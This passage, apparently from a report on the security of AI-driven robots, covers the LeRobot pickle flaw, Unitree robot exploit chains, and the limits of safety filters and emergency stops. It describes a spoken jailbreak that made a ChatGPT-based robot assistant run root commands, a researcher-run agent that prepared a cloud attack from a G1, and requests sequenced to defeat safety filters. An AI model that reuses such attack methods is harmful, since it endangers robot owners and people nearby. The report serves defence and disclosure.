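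The flaw does owe its origin and its importance to AI. LeRobot sends data over a network because large policies need a powerful processor, and machine-learning programmers habitually use pickle. An attacker also gains access to a learned model that can move machinery. Hugging Face knew pickle was dangerous and had created safetensors to replace it. LeRobot's code even contained comments that made a security scanner ignore the pickle calls, which SecureLayer7 takes as a strong sign that someone had seen the warning and suppressed it.

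Steven Palma, LeRobot's technical lead, said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News that the library had so far been mainly a tool for research and prototypes, "which is why deployment security hasn't been a strong focus until now". He said the team would give security more attention as companies put the library into production. His explanation is reasonable, since a laboratory with one arm and a private network risks little by leaving out authentication, and the guide's examples keep the server on a single computer.

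It is a weaker reason for the slow repair, since the team knew of the problem by January and the flaw was still open in late April. The 0.6.0 release in July added a dedicated tool for deploying policies on robots, and plug-ins from other developers connect the library to industrial arms such as the UR5e. Hugging Face's guide explains how to connect a robot to a server over a network but doesn't mention authentication or encryption. Strands Labs, which makes a robot toolkit linked to Amazon's cloud business, does tell users to consider robot authentication and code hidden in downloaded policies before working outside a trusted laboratory.

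## Unitree G1: from a nearby radio signal to control of the robot

The Unitree G1 is a walking humanoid robot made by Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company that also builds robot dogs. It weighs about 41 kilograms and costs about $20,000. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente hackeados* (Piacente, 2026) reports that laboratories and some police departments already use the G1. Someone near a G1 could take it over by Bluetooth, whereas an attacker had to reach LeRobot's policy server over a network.

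Between September 2025 and August 2026, several research groups published ways to take control of Unitree robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025) that researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The large number of published flaws is therefore weak evidence that the G1 is less secure than its competitors.

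### The computer and its connections

One of the G1's computers, the Locomotion PC, controls the motors, camera and speaker. The robot's programs, including an AI chat service called `chat_go`, exchange messages through DDS middleware. An attacker with root access (full administrator rights) can read and change everything on the computer.

Outsiders can reach the robot in four ways:

- **Bluetooth Low Energy**, a short-range radio link. The owner's phone uses it to give the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network.
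- **The local network**, by Wi-Fi or cable.
- **The handheld remote control**, which has its own radio link.
- **The internet**, through Unitree's cloud service.

### UniPwn: the same keys in every robot

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth set-up. Unitree had built the same encryption keys into every robot, and Makris had already posted them online in July. Anyone with the keys could pass the robot's identity check. The robot then did not check the Wi-Fi name and password for commands, so an attacker could use those fields to run programs as root.

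The flaw affected the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs because Unitree derives their software from the same code. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, lists the affected firmware (the software the maker installs on a device) as versions up to 1.4.4 for the G1 and up to 1.1.8 for the Go2.

Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only restarted a robot. From how the flaw worked, they predicted that an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help, and Makris added that an attacker could steal data and block later firmware updates.

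The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. They also tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police in the United Kingdom, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer. On 29 September, Unitree said that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

### The Alias Robotics assessment

In the same month, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the G1's software and network traffic. They found that the robot did not encrypt its DDS messages, so someone on the same network could record its sound, video, laser scans and joint readings just by intercepting the traffic. Two of the programs that connect to the internet also did not verify the server's identity.

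The G1 sent a status report to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. During a ten-minute recording, the reports contained battery data, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of each joint, and a list of running services. The researchers also saw programs that captured sound, video and maps of the surroundings, but state that they could not confirm whether this data left the robot. The evidence is therefore weaker for the abstract's description of the robot as a covert surveillance device.

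Their traffic figures do not settle the question. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits a second, but they measured roughly a million bits a second on the main connection and do not explain the difference. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw*, Unitree says that its robots work offline by default and that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status.

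The team also ran an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out its own steps, on the G1's computer. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared an attack on Unitree's cloud. The cloud rejected an anonymous login, and the researchers chose not to go further. Their test shows that an intruder could use a G1 as a base for exploring a company's network, but it does not show that the attack on the cloud would have worked. The researchers conclude that humanoids need AI-driven defences, a type of product that Alias Robotics develops.

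Despite these findings, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. They also wrote, when comparing it with the rest of the industry, that it has no built-in secret keys, which contradicts their description of the Bluetooth flaw.

### Takeover by radio and voice

In December 2025, the security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. After about a minute the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist (Qiao, 2025, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*).

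Later that month, Darknavy's researchers explained several ways to break into the robots at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. One was through the handheld remote control, whose radio link had no encryption and only a very short identifying code. The researchers found the code by trying possible values, and could then steer other people's robots without the pairing password. Unitree replied that only the next generation of hardware can fix this, according to heise's *39C3*.

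Another route used the robot's AI assistant, which relied on one of OpenAI's ChatGPT models to turn spoken requests into actions. *Skynet Starter Kit* (Qu, Xu and Xiao) reports that a single spoken or typed sentence made the assistant run commands as root. The attack did not require fooling the learned model that moves the robot.

This attack combined an AI-specific weakness, the language model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, with an ordinary one, the assistant's permission to run system commands. No software update fully prevents jailbreaks, but a programmer can remove that permission. If the assistant could only choose from a short list of gestures and movements, the same sentence might make the robot move at the wrong moment but would not give the attacker control of its computer.

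Darknavy showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeed, so the results cannot be compared with the jailbreak success rates in earlier sections. Qu and colleagues also combined the voice attack with a flaw in the cloud service, and state that this let them take over any Unitree robot connected to the internet. Using that access to control thousands of robots at once remained theoretical.

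Unitree had disguised the code that controls movement so thoroughly that the researchers needed two weeks to decipher it. This protected Unitree's designs and the restrictions on its cheaper models, but it didn't stop strangers from getting into the robot. After deciphering the code, the researchers could unlock restricted movements, and they made the robot punch a dummy when it heard a code word. The next section covers attacks on movement limits.

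### The Go2 flaws

Olivier Laflamme and a colleague bought a Go2 robot dog in October 2025 and found the first of two serious flaws within two days. Laflamme published both in late February in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026).

The first flaw, CVE-2026-27509, was in the middleware. The Go2 feature that lets owners program the robot with small scripts accepted DDS messages without checking who had sent them, so anyone who could send one could run a program as root.

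By the time the pair reported the flaw, a newer firmware version had blocked those messages on the consumer model. They soon found a second route to the same faulty code, and this route became CVE-2026-27510. Unitree's phone app stored ready-made actions in a database on the phone, and the robot accepted whatever that database contained. An attacker who changed an entry could make the robot run their own program. The script feature still ran code with full rights, even though the messages were blocked.

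Laflamme confirmed both flaws in versions 1.1.7 to 1.1.11, though in 1.1.11 the first flaw affected only the education model (EDU). On 24 February, Unitree released version 1.1.13 to fix the second flaw and began to review scripts that users upload to its marketplace. Laflamme expected the first flaw to remain on the EDU model because its buyers need to send the robot their own commands.

A robot for researchers has to accept programs that its maker did not write. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer whom Qiao interviewed, explained that Unitree often shipped its robots with open remote login and low-level control to make them easier to debug, while carmakers usually switch off such access in finished cars. But the EDU model does not need anonymous access to support open programming, because researchers could still program a robot that accepts commands only from people with the right key.

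Also in February, the group Austin Hackers Anonymous registered a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware updates. The weakness affects all current models, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), there was no known way to get an altered update onto a robot unnoticed.

### UniBLEed: two routes to full control

On 27 August 2026, Laflamme published UniBLEed, the result of about three months' work on the G1 EDU. It consists of two chains of flaws, each ending in root access to the Locomotion PC. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots and that they affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2.

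**The network chain (CVE-2026-76639)** starts from the same local network as the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes how three controls failed:

1. A program that forwards messages from the network into the middleware did not ask senders to identify themselves.
2. The robot stored an encryption key in a file that every program on the computer could read.
3. `chat_go` lets users upload documents for the chatbot to draw on. It did not check the file names properly, so an uploaded file could end up outside the chatbot's own folder.

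A separate service, `bashrunner`, runs scripts from a trusted folder as root, so a file planted in that folder ran with full control of the computer. The flaw was in the ordinary code that handles the language model's documents, not in the model itself.

**The Bluetooth chain (CVE-2026-76640)** starts from a device near the robot. Unlike UniPwn, it does not depend on a key that all robots share. Unitree had probably given each robot its own Bluetooth key by version 1.4.5, since UniPwn affects versions up to 1.4.4 and UniBLEed affects versions from 1.4.5.

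The robot sent an encrypted copy of its key to any device that asked, without requiring Bluetooth pairing. Only Unitree's cloud could decrypt the copy, but *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, not just the robot's owner. With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and then exploit a memory error in its Bluetooth software to gain root access. Laflamme used part of the network chain to make this exploit reliable.

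On the CVSS 4.0 scale, the network chain scores 8.7 and the Bluetooth chain scores 7.7. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth attack as complex, which lowers the score. It also records no harm to other systems, although Laflamme had used one G1 to attack another. As with LeRobot, the score describes the flaw in one machine, so an owner with several G1s in a room has to consider separately the risk that one could be used to attack the others.

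### What root access exposes

An attacker with root access to the Locomotion PC has compromised the whole robot at runtime. They can watch through its cameras, replace the images before they reach the learned models, or bypass the models and command the motors directly. They can also tamper with the model weights stored on the robot.

Researchers have demonstrated only some of these consequences:

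| Consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Root access to the Locomotion PC | Laflamme reproduced it on four robots |
| Live camera pictures and control of the speaker | Darknavy demonstrated it |
| Violent movement while the owner's controller has no effect | Darknavy demonstrated it in front of a journalist |
| Infection of a second G1 | Laflamme tested it on two robots in one room |
| Replacing the vision models or planting a backdoor in them | Laflamme inferred it from root access |
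| Switching off collision detection | Laflamme inferred it from root access |
| Infection spreading through a warehouse or campus | Laflamme and others inferred it from the flaw |

The inferences about the models and collision detection are probably correct, since both run as software on the robot. A tester would still have to check whether the robot keeps walking with an altered model, and whether any part of its motor hardware blocks dangerous commands.

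The claim that infection can spread between robots is less certain. A G1 can infect another only within Bluetooth range, which humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* puts at roughly 30 metres for UniPwn. Walls, switched-off robots and differences in firmware would slow an outbreak. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that demonstrators at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, showed compromised robots attacking others. This supports the claim, but no one has published a test with a large group of robots.

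Unitree's cloud fix makes it much harder for an infection to spread between robots, because an infected robot can no longer get a neighbour's key with just any account. But if an operator registers a whole fleet to one account, someone who steals that account's password could probably still request the key of every robot in the fleet.

### A repair for each failed control

| Failed control | Repair | What an attacker could still do |
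|---|---|---|
| All robots shared the same Bluetooth keys (UniPwn) | A different key for each robot | Get one robot's key from its owner, its storage or the cloud |
| The cloud decrypted keys for any account (UniBLEed) | A check that the account owns the robot | Steal the owner's account or use a key copied earlier |
| The robot answered Bluetooth requests without pairing (UniBLEed) | Pairing that requires a button press on the robot | Reach the robot by another route, or press the button |
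| Programs obeyed messages from unknown senders (Go2, UniBLEed) | Authenticated middleware messages | Take over a program that may send such messages |
| The AI assistant could run system commands, and `chat_go` could write files outside its folder | Fewer privileges for AI components | Mislead the assistant within the few actions it has left |
| The robot shared a network with other machines | A separate network | Use Bluetooth or the remote control's radio |

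**Unique keys** limit the damage from a single theft. With UniPwn, anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could attack all of them. If each robot has its own key, extracting one exposes only that robot, provided that the service holding the keys also checks who is requesting them. The keys also have to be replaceable. An attacker who collected keys before July 2026 may still have working ones, because the cloud check does not change keys already obtained.

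**Middleware authentication** gives each program on the robot its own identity. DDS has an optional security extension for this, which ROS 2 supports but does not switch on by default. Each program gets a certificate and a signed list of the channels it may read from or send on. Before accepting a message, the receiver checks the sender's certificate and its permission to use the channel. The extension can also encrypt messages, which would have prevented the eavesdropping that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues described.

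On the warehouse arm, the camera program could then publish images but not movement commands, and only the policy and the safety filter could write to the channel that leads to the motors. A contractor on the Wi-Fi would have no certificate.

The permissions have to be narrow, and programs that connect the middleware to the outside world need special care. On the G1, a bridge program carried messages from the network into DDS. If that bridge held a valid certificate and forwarded everything it received, DDS would accept a stranger's message as if the bridge had sent it. The bridge therefore has to identify its users before forwarding their messages. Authentication no longer helps once an attacker has root access, because they can read the certificates stored on the computer and use them to send messages as any of its programs.

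Giving the G1's AI components fewer privileges would have interrupted both attacks that went through its chat features. The operating system can confine `chat_go` to one folder, so that a badly checked file name causes an error instead of placing a file elsewhere. The voice assistant can run under an account with no administrator rights and send its requests to a small program that accepts only a fixed list of actions. This program checks each request in ordinary code, so persuasive wording does not affect the result. The list also needs checking, because the Go2's list in the RoboPAIR experiments included switching off obstacle avoidance.

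`bashrunner` also needs to check a signature on each script, because it ran with full rights any script it found in a trusted folder. This check would have stopped the planted file, as long as the signing key was not stored on the robot.

**Putting the robot on a separate network** is the main measure an owner can take without Unitree's help. Mayoral-Vilches recommends connecting the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and switching off Bluetooth, but says owners have to hack the robot themselves to secure it properly. Piacente reports that researchers advise limiting the robots' permissions, requiring signed firmware and reviewing public purchasing contracts.

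Isolating the robot on its own network keeps strangers on the office Wi-Fi away from its unprotected messages and keeps an intruder on the robot away from the office computers. But an attacker with the robot's key could make an unpatched G1 leave that network and join another, because the Bluetooth chain allowed changes to the Wi-Fi settings. Isolation also does not affect the remote control's radio. A robot that needs a cloud language model to talk cannot be fully offline, so its owner has to allow that one connection and block the rest.

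### Which flaws Unitree has fixed

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fix | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn (CVE-2025-35027) | G1 up to 1.4.4, Go2 up to 1.1.8, also H1 and B2 | Unitree reported most fixes complete in September 2025 | No published independent check |
| Remote control radio | G1 | Next hardware generation | Not applicable |
| Go2 middleware (CVE-2026-27509) | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | 1.1.13, but probably not on EDU models | Unitree only |
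| Go2 app database (CVE-2026-27510) | Go2 1.1.7 to 1.1.11 | 1.1.13, February 2026 | Unitree only |
| UniBLEed, cloud part | G1 EDU | Ownership check, July 2026 | Laflamme, who says it breaks the demonstrated attack |
| UniBLEed, robot part (CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640) | G1 EDU 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | 1.5.5.0, September 2026 | Unitree only |

It is unclear whether UniPwn has been fixed. In September 2026 humanoid.guide passed on a report that independent researchers had not documented any public patch and that the faulty design was still in use. That is hard to reconcile with the CVE entry, which lists affected versions only up to 1.4.4, or with the different key system that Laflamme found. Owners should still install the newest firmware, since the later flaws affect versions after 1.4.4.

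On 28 August, the day after publication, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any fixed firmware version for UniBLEed. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that this version should block the attack but that Laflamme has not tested it. The July cloud change is therefore the only repair that an outside researcher has confirmed. It does not stop the network chain, which does not depend on the cloud, so anyone on the local network can still attack a G1 EDU with older firmware.

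### From silence to bug bounties

Unitree handled the report of the second Bluetooth attack better than the report of the first. In 2025 it stopped answering Makris and Finisterre after about two months, and they published before a fix was ready. Makris had earlier found a hidden way into another Unitree robot, the Go1, and asked whether the company was adding such flaws deliberately or through carelessness.

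Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025. When Laflamme wrote about the Go2 in late October, the company answered the next day, and on 19 November it opened an official channel for reporting flaws. But a researcher at a Chinese laboratory, who apparently did not know it was private, posted on social media a confidential report that the pair had shared only with Unitree. The first fix that Laflamme could tie to a specific version came about four months after the first report.

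In 2026 Unitree added the cloud ownership check about two months after Laflamme reported the problem and before the details became public. It paid $5,000 for the two UniBLEed chains, and the total for the work later reached $6,700. Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal. Laflamme was paid by the company, but had also written in February that its security staff were overstretched.

Unitree has become quicker at fixing its cloud than its robots. A change to the cloud protects every customer at once, while new firmware helps only those who install it. The remote control's radio will stay open on every G1 already sold. A buyer can ask for a written list of the flaws fixed in each firmware version before putting a G1 near the public.

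## Safety filters between the model and the motors

A sticker, a forged note, a backdoor or an intruder on the policy server can injure someone only by making the motors do something wrong. A safety filter therefore checks each movement command just before it reaches the motor controller. The check requires the positions of the robot and nearby people but not the policy's reason for choosing the movement, so the same filter can work against new attacks. It compares a distance or a speed with a limit, instead of looking for harm in the wording of a plan.

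A safety filter can stop a hospital robot from running into a patient, but not from slowly handing over the wrong medicine, because it cannot detect when a permitted movement is the wrong one.

### How a filter limits a movement

Many filters use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the method, which has three parts:

1. **A safety margin.** Engineers define a number $h$ that depends on the robot's state $x$, such as its position. The robot is safe as long as $h(x)\ge 0$.
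2. **A bound on how fast the margin may shrink.** The filter requires $\dot h\ge-\gamma h$, where $\dot h$ is the margin's rate of change and $\gamma$ is a rate that the engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.
3. **The smallest change to the command.** Of all the commands $u$ that respect the bound, the filter sends the one closest to the policy's command:

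$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma\,h(x)$$

Ames and colleagues prove that if a robot starts with a margin of zero or more and follows this rule, its margin will never fall below zero. If a disturbance pushes the margin below zero, the rule brings it back toward zero. The proof assumes that the filter has access to the robot's state and that some command always satisfies the bound.

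For example, if a robot must stay at least half a metre from people, then $h=d-0.5$ m, where $d$ is the distance to the person. With $\gamma$ set to 1 per second and a person 1.5 metres away, the margin $h$ is 1.0 metre and the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s at most. The filter therefore halves a policy command of 2 m/s toward the person and leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. If the commanded movement is diagonal, the filter reduces only the velocity component toward the person.

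If the robot's sensors overstate the distance by 0.5 metres, the filter calculates a margin of 1.5 metres and allows 1.5 m/s:

| True distance | Highest approach speed, accurate sensors | Highest approach speed, distance overstated by 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | Must retreat at 0.4 m/s or more | 0.1 m/s |

A robot that has accurate sensors and always moves at the highest permitted speed is still 57 centimetres from the person after 2.7 seconds. With the faulty reading, it is 10 centimetres away, and the filter lets it keep moving until it reaches the person. An error as large as the margin removes the protection. A patch that hides the person from the camera is worse, because the filter then has no distance to check.

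The person in this example stands still. If they walked towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, it would have to back away at 0.6 m/s, and an arm bolted to a table would soon run out of room.

### Allowing for sensor errors

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a filter that allows for a limited measurement error. The simplest way is to subtract the largest expected error from the measured distance. With an allowance of 0.5 metres, the robot in the example would be safe again, but it would stop a metre from people whenever its sensors were accurate. Engineers usually estimate the largest error from normal operation, but an attacker can cause a larger one.

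A second set of sensors can help if the attacker controls only one set. In tests reported in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

### A filter on a vision-language-action model

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter between the π0.5 policy and a robot arm. At the start of each run, a vision-language model names an object that the arm must not touch, and a depth camera measures its position and size. The filter then tracks the object as it moves and keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. A check takes 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of cases, so the filter can examine every command in a chunk.

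In simulation, the filter cut the share of runs in which the arm disturbed the object from 66 to 27 per cent, and raised the share in which it finished the task without disturbing the object from 29 to 50 per cent. A real arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The tests involved no attacker, so these were the policy's ordinary mistakes.

Collisions still occurred because the camera only estimates the object's position, and the filter updates that estimate once every few steps. The mathematical proof therefore does not cover the real system, as Agarwal acknowledges. An attacker could also mislead the vision-language model that names the object.

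A designer must also decide what the filter does when no command satisfies the bound. Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command, which is the wrong choice if an attacker controls the policy. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead brakes as hard as its motors allow. Braking is safer for an arm on a fixed base, but it can make a walking robot fall.

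### Attacking the filter with ordinary requests

In *Not an Accident* (October 2026), Bao, Li and colleagues showed that someone can defeat a safety filter without misleading the policy or the sensors. They tested seven filters in the SPARK simulator and on a Unitree G1: the control barrier function, the related safe set and sublevel safe set algorithms, and four variants that relax the rules when the robot cannot satisfy all of them at once.

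The attacker gives the robot an extra task between two others. For example, a visitor asks a hospital robot to fetch a glass of water while it is delivering medication. Both tasks are safe on their own, but the extra one leaves the robot's arm in a position from which the filter cannot prevent a collision during the original task.

The attacker needs only the interface that every user has, but must know which filter the robot uses, how its makers configured it, where the obstacles are, and where the original task starts and ends. Bao and colleagues argue that an attacker could learn the filter's settings by buying the same model of robot and analysing its software.

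The attack works because a real arm cannot change speed instantly. Many filters therefore include the approach speed in the margin:

$$h=d-d_{\min}+k\,\dot d$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the required distance, $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes (negative when the arm is approaching), and $k$ is a setting. When the margin is too small, some filters require it to recover at a fixed rate $D$, so that $\dot d+k\ddot d\ge D$, where $\ddot d$ is the rate at which $\dot d$ changes. An arm can meet this requirement by braking while still approaching.

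If $k$ is 0.5 seconds and $D$ is 0.5 m/s, an arm that approaches at 1 m/s and brakes only as much as the rule requires travels about 23 centimetres more before it reverses. If the filter first acts when the obstacle is 15 centimetres away, the arm hits the obstacle even though its motion satisfies the rule throughout.

A higher $D$ makes the arm brake harder, but if the motors aren't strong enough, no permitted command exists. In one simulated case, raising the rate stopped the attack at first, but beyond a certain point the attack worked again. The safe range was narrow and depended on the task and the obstacle. These filters also plan only one step ahead, so they can avoid one collision by moving the arm into a position where the next is unavoidable.

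| What the researchers tested | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an attack exists | Simulation with one obstacle, which the researchers placed to suit the attack | At least one attack on each of the seven filters |
| Whether it works on a real robot | G1 using only its upper body, one fixed obstacle, one scenario per filter | The same failure with all seven |
| How easily a program finds attacks | Simulated scenarios already known to be vulnerable, 125 attempts each | 66% of attempts succeeded, compared with 35% for random search |

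The researchers selected scenarios in which an attack was possible, so the 66 per cent is not the attack success rate for a typical robot. Bao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how common such scenarios are. A real attacker also cannot choose how the furniture is arranged. According to the abstract, their program found three times as many attacks as random search, but the published counts, 3,277 and 1,760, give a ratio of 1.9.

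The hardware result still shows that the failures are not simulator errors. According to the paper's ethics statement, no humanoid uses the tested filters by default yet, so makers have time to respond. The weakness is in settings that engineers choose by hand, so retraining the policy would not remove it.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the robot should not accept new tasks in the middle of a scheduled sequence. This would make the robot somewhat less flexible, but a maker could introduce it without changing the filter. They also suggest filters that adapt their settings to the surroundings. They think a complete solution needs a filter that predicts whether a safe command will still exist later, which remains an open research problem. They did not test any of these defences.

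### Equipment that does not depend on the model

An intruder who controls the computer running a filter can switch the filter off, as with the movement limits on a LeRobot arm. Factories therefore also use safety-rated equipment that has its own sensors and processors and a calculated rate of dangerous failures. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop circuit with about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, which meets the highest of five performance levels.

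Such figures cover only faulty components. An intruder who can change a safety controller's settings could defeat it without any component failing. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements.

**Independent distance sensing** measures where people are without using the policy's cameras. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when the person reaches the protective field. A label that misleads the policy's camera does not change the distance the scanner measures.

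**Speed and separation monitoring** is the general name for slowing or stopping a robot according to its distance from people. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula for the required distance from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped.
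- $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking.
- $C$ is an allowance for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

Parma and colleagues use the same reasoning to set a speed limit for an industrial arm. They assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, that the arm reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and that at least 0.25 metres must always remain between them. When the person is 1.5 metres away, their formula limits the arm to about 1.0 m/s, and at 0.49 metres the arm must stop.

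The result is only as reliable as these assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which weaker brakes, a reaction 60 milliseconds slower and 10 centimetres more sensor uncertainty together raise the required distance from 1.90 to 2.86 metres, mostly because of the brakes. An attacker who delays messages to the robot could also make a previously safe distance too short.

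Monitoring can also greatly reduce production. In a simulation of just over four hours by Parma and colleagues, an arm with standard speed and separation monitoring completed 41 laps of its task. With a filter that let it move around a person, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path, which creates a new risk of hitting something else.

Force limits let a robot touch a person, but only gently. They still work when every sensor has missed the person, so they are a useful last defence. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes the force and pressure limits from ISO/TS 15066. However, a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can cause injury if the gripper is holding a knife.

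**Emergency stops** follow IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. *Physical AI* notes that they must generally use category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. After a stop, a person must reset the system before the robot may move again, so a hijacked policy cannot restart the arm by itself.

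### Stopping a robot that can fall

Cutting the power makes most industrial arms safe because brakes hold the joints. A walking humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting its power can make it fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens tried to build a conventional safety system around a G1. The robot carried small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre area. A conveyor enclosed most of the area, and a light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. When someone crossed the curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent a wireless command, and the robot's own software brought it to a balanced standstill.

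| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| The safety controller reads the signal and decides | 19–50 ms |
| The wireless message travels to the robot | 30–39 ms |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| The robot stops and stands still | 300–1,000 ms |

The worst case is about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed the standard assumes, covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the work area. The robot may also be walking towards the person. If the wireless link fails, the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, which raises the worst case to almost 1.3 seconds.

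In 12 tests in which the team interrupted communication, the robot took 0.5 to 1.3 seconds to stop and never fell. With so few tests, the true rate of falls could still be as high as about 22 per cent.

The main difficulty is the last step, stopping the robot itself. The light curtain and the controller can meet the highest performance level, but the robot's stop has no rating because it depends on Unitree's balancing software and an ordinary computer. UniBLEed gave attackers root access to that computer, with which they could probably make the robot ignore the stop command. Cutting a hijacked humanoid's power and letting it fall may then do less harm than leaving it running, provided that nobody is within reach.

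Stopping safely also depends on what the robot is doing. A G1 with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping policy for the G1 that succeeded in 96.4 per cent of about 180,000 simulated attempts. Falls became more common at around 2 to 3 m/s. On a real G1, the policy failed in one to three of 30 attempts for each of the three easiest movements tested, and in 28 of 30 for the hardest.

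A second component estimates whether an upright stop is still possible. If not, the robot lets its joints give way with some resistance to soften the fall. In simulation, this component wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in a fall. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes using such estimates earlier, to keep the robot in states from which it can stop. Both systems are learned models, so an attacker who can alter weights on the robot could tamper with them too.

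Existing standards offer limited help. IEC 60204-1 allows power to stay on after an emergency stop if this prevents further hazards and a monitor checks that the machine stays still, but the G1 has no safety-rated monitor for this. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 excludes applications with mobile platforms.

In June 2026, ISO listed ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for self-balancing industrial robots, as a committee draft. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a G1 on police patrol.

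## What robot makers and vulnerability databases disclose

A company that buys a robot arm for its warehouse cannot repeat the experiments described so far, so it has to judge the arm's security from documents such as the maker's model cards, assessments by outside researchers, security advisories and public databases of known flaws.

### Google DeepMind's documents for its robot models

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini Robotics models, which other companies build into their robots. A reasoning model, ER (embodied reasoning), plans from instructions and camera video, and a vision-language-action model produces the movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the November version as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Agile Robots,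 Apptronik and Boston Dynamics already have it. Apptronik's humanoids used it to assemble car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96 per cent success rate.

A buyer has to collect the safety information for Gemini Robotics ER 2 from several places. Its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to the card for another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, for known limitations and acceptable use. The ER 2 card also contains no safety results and refers readers to the charts in the release post, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026).

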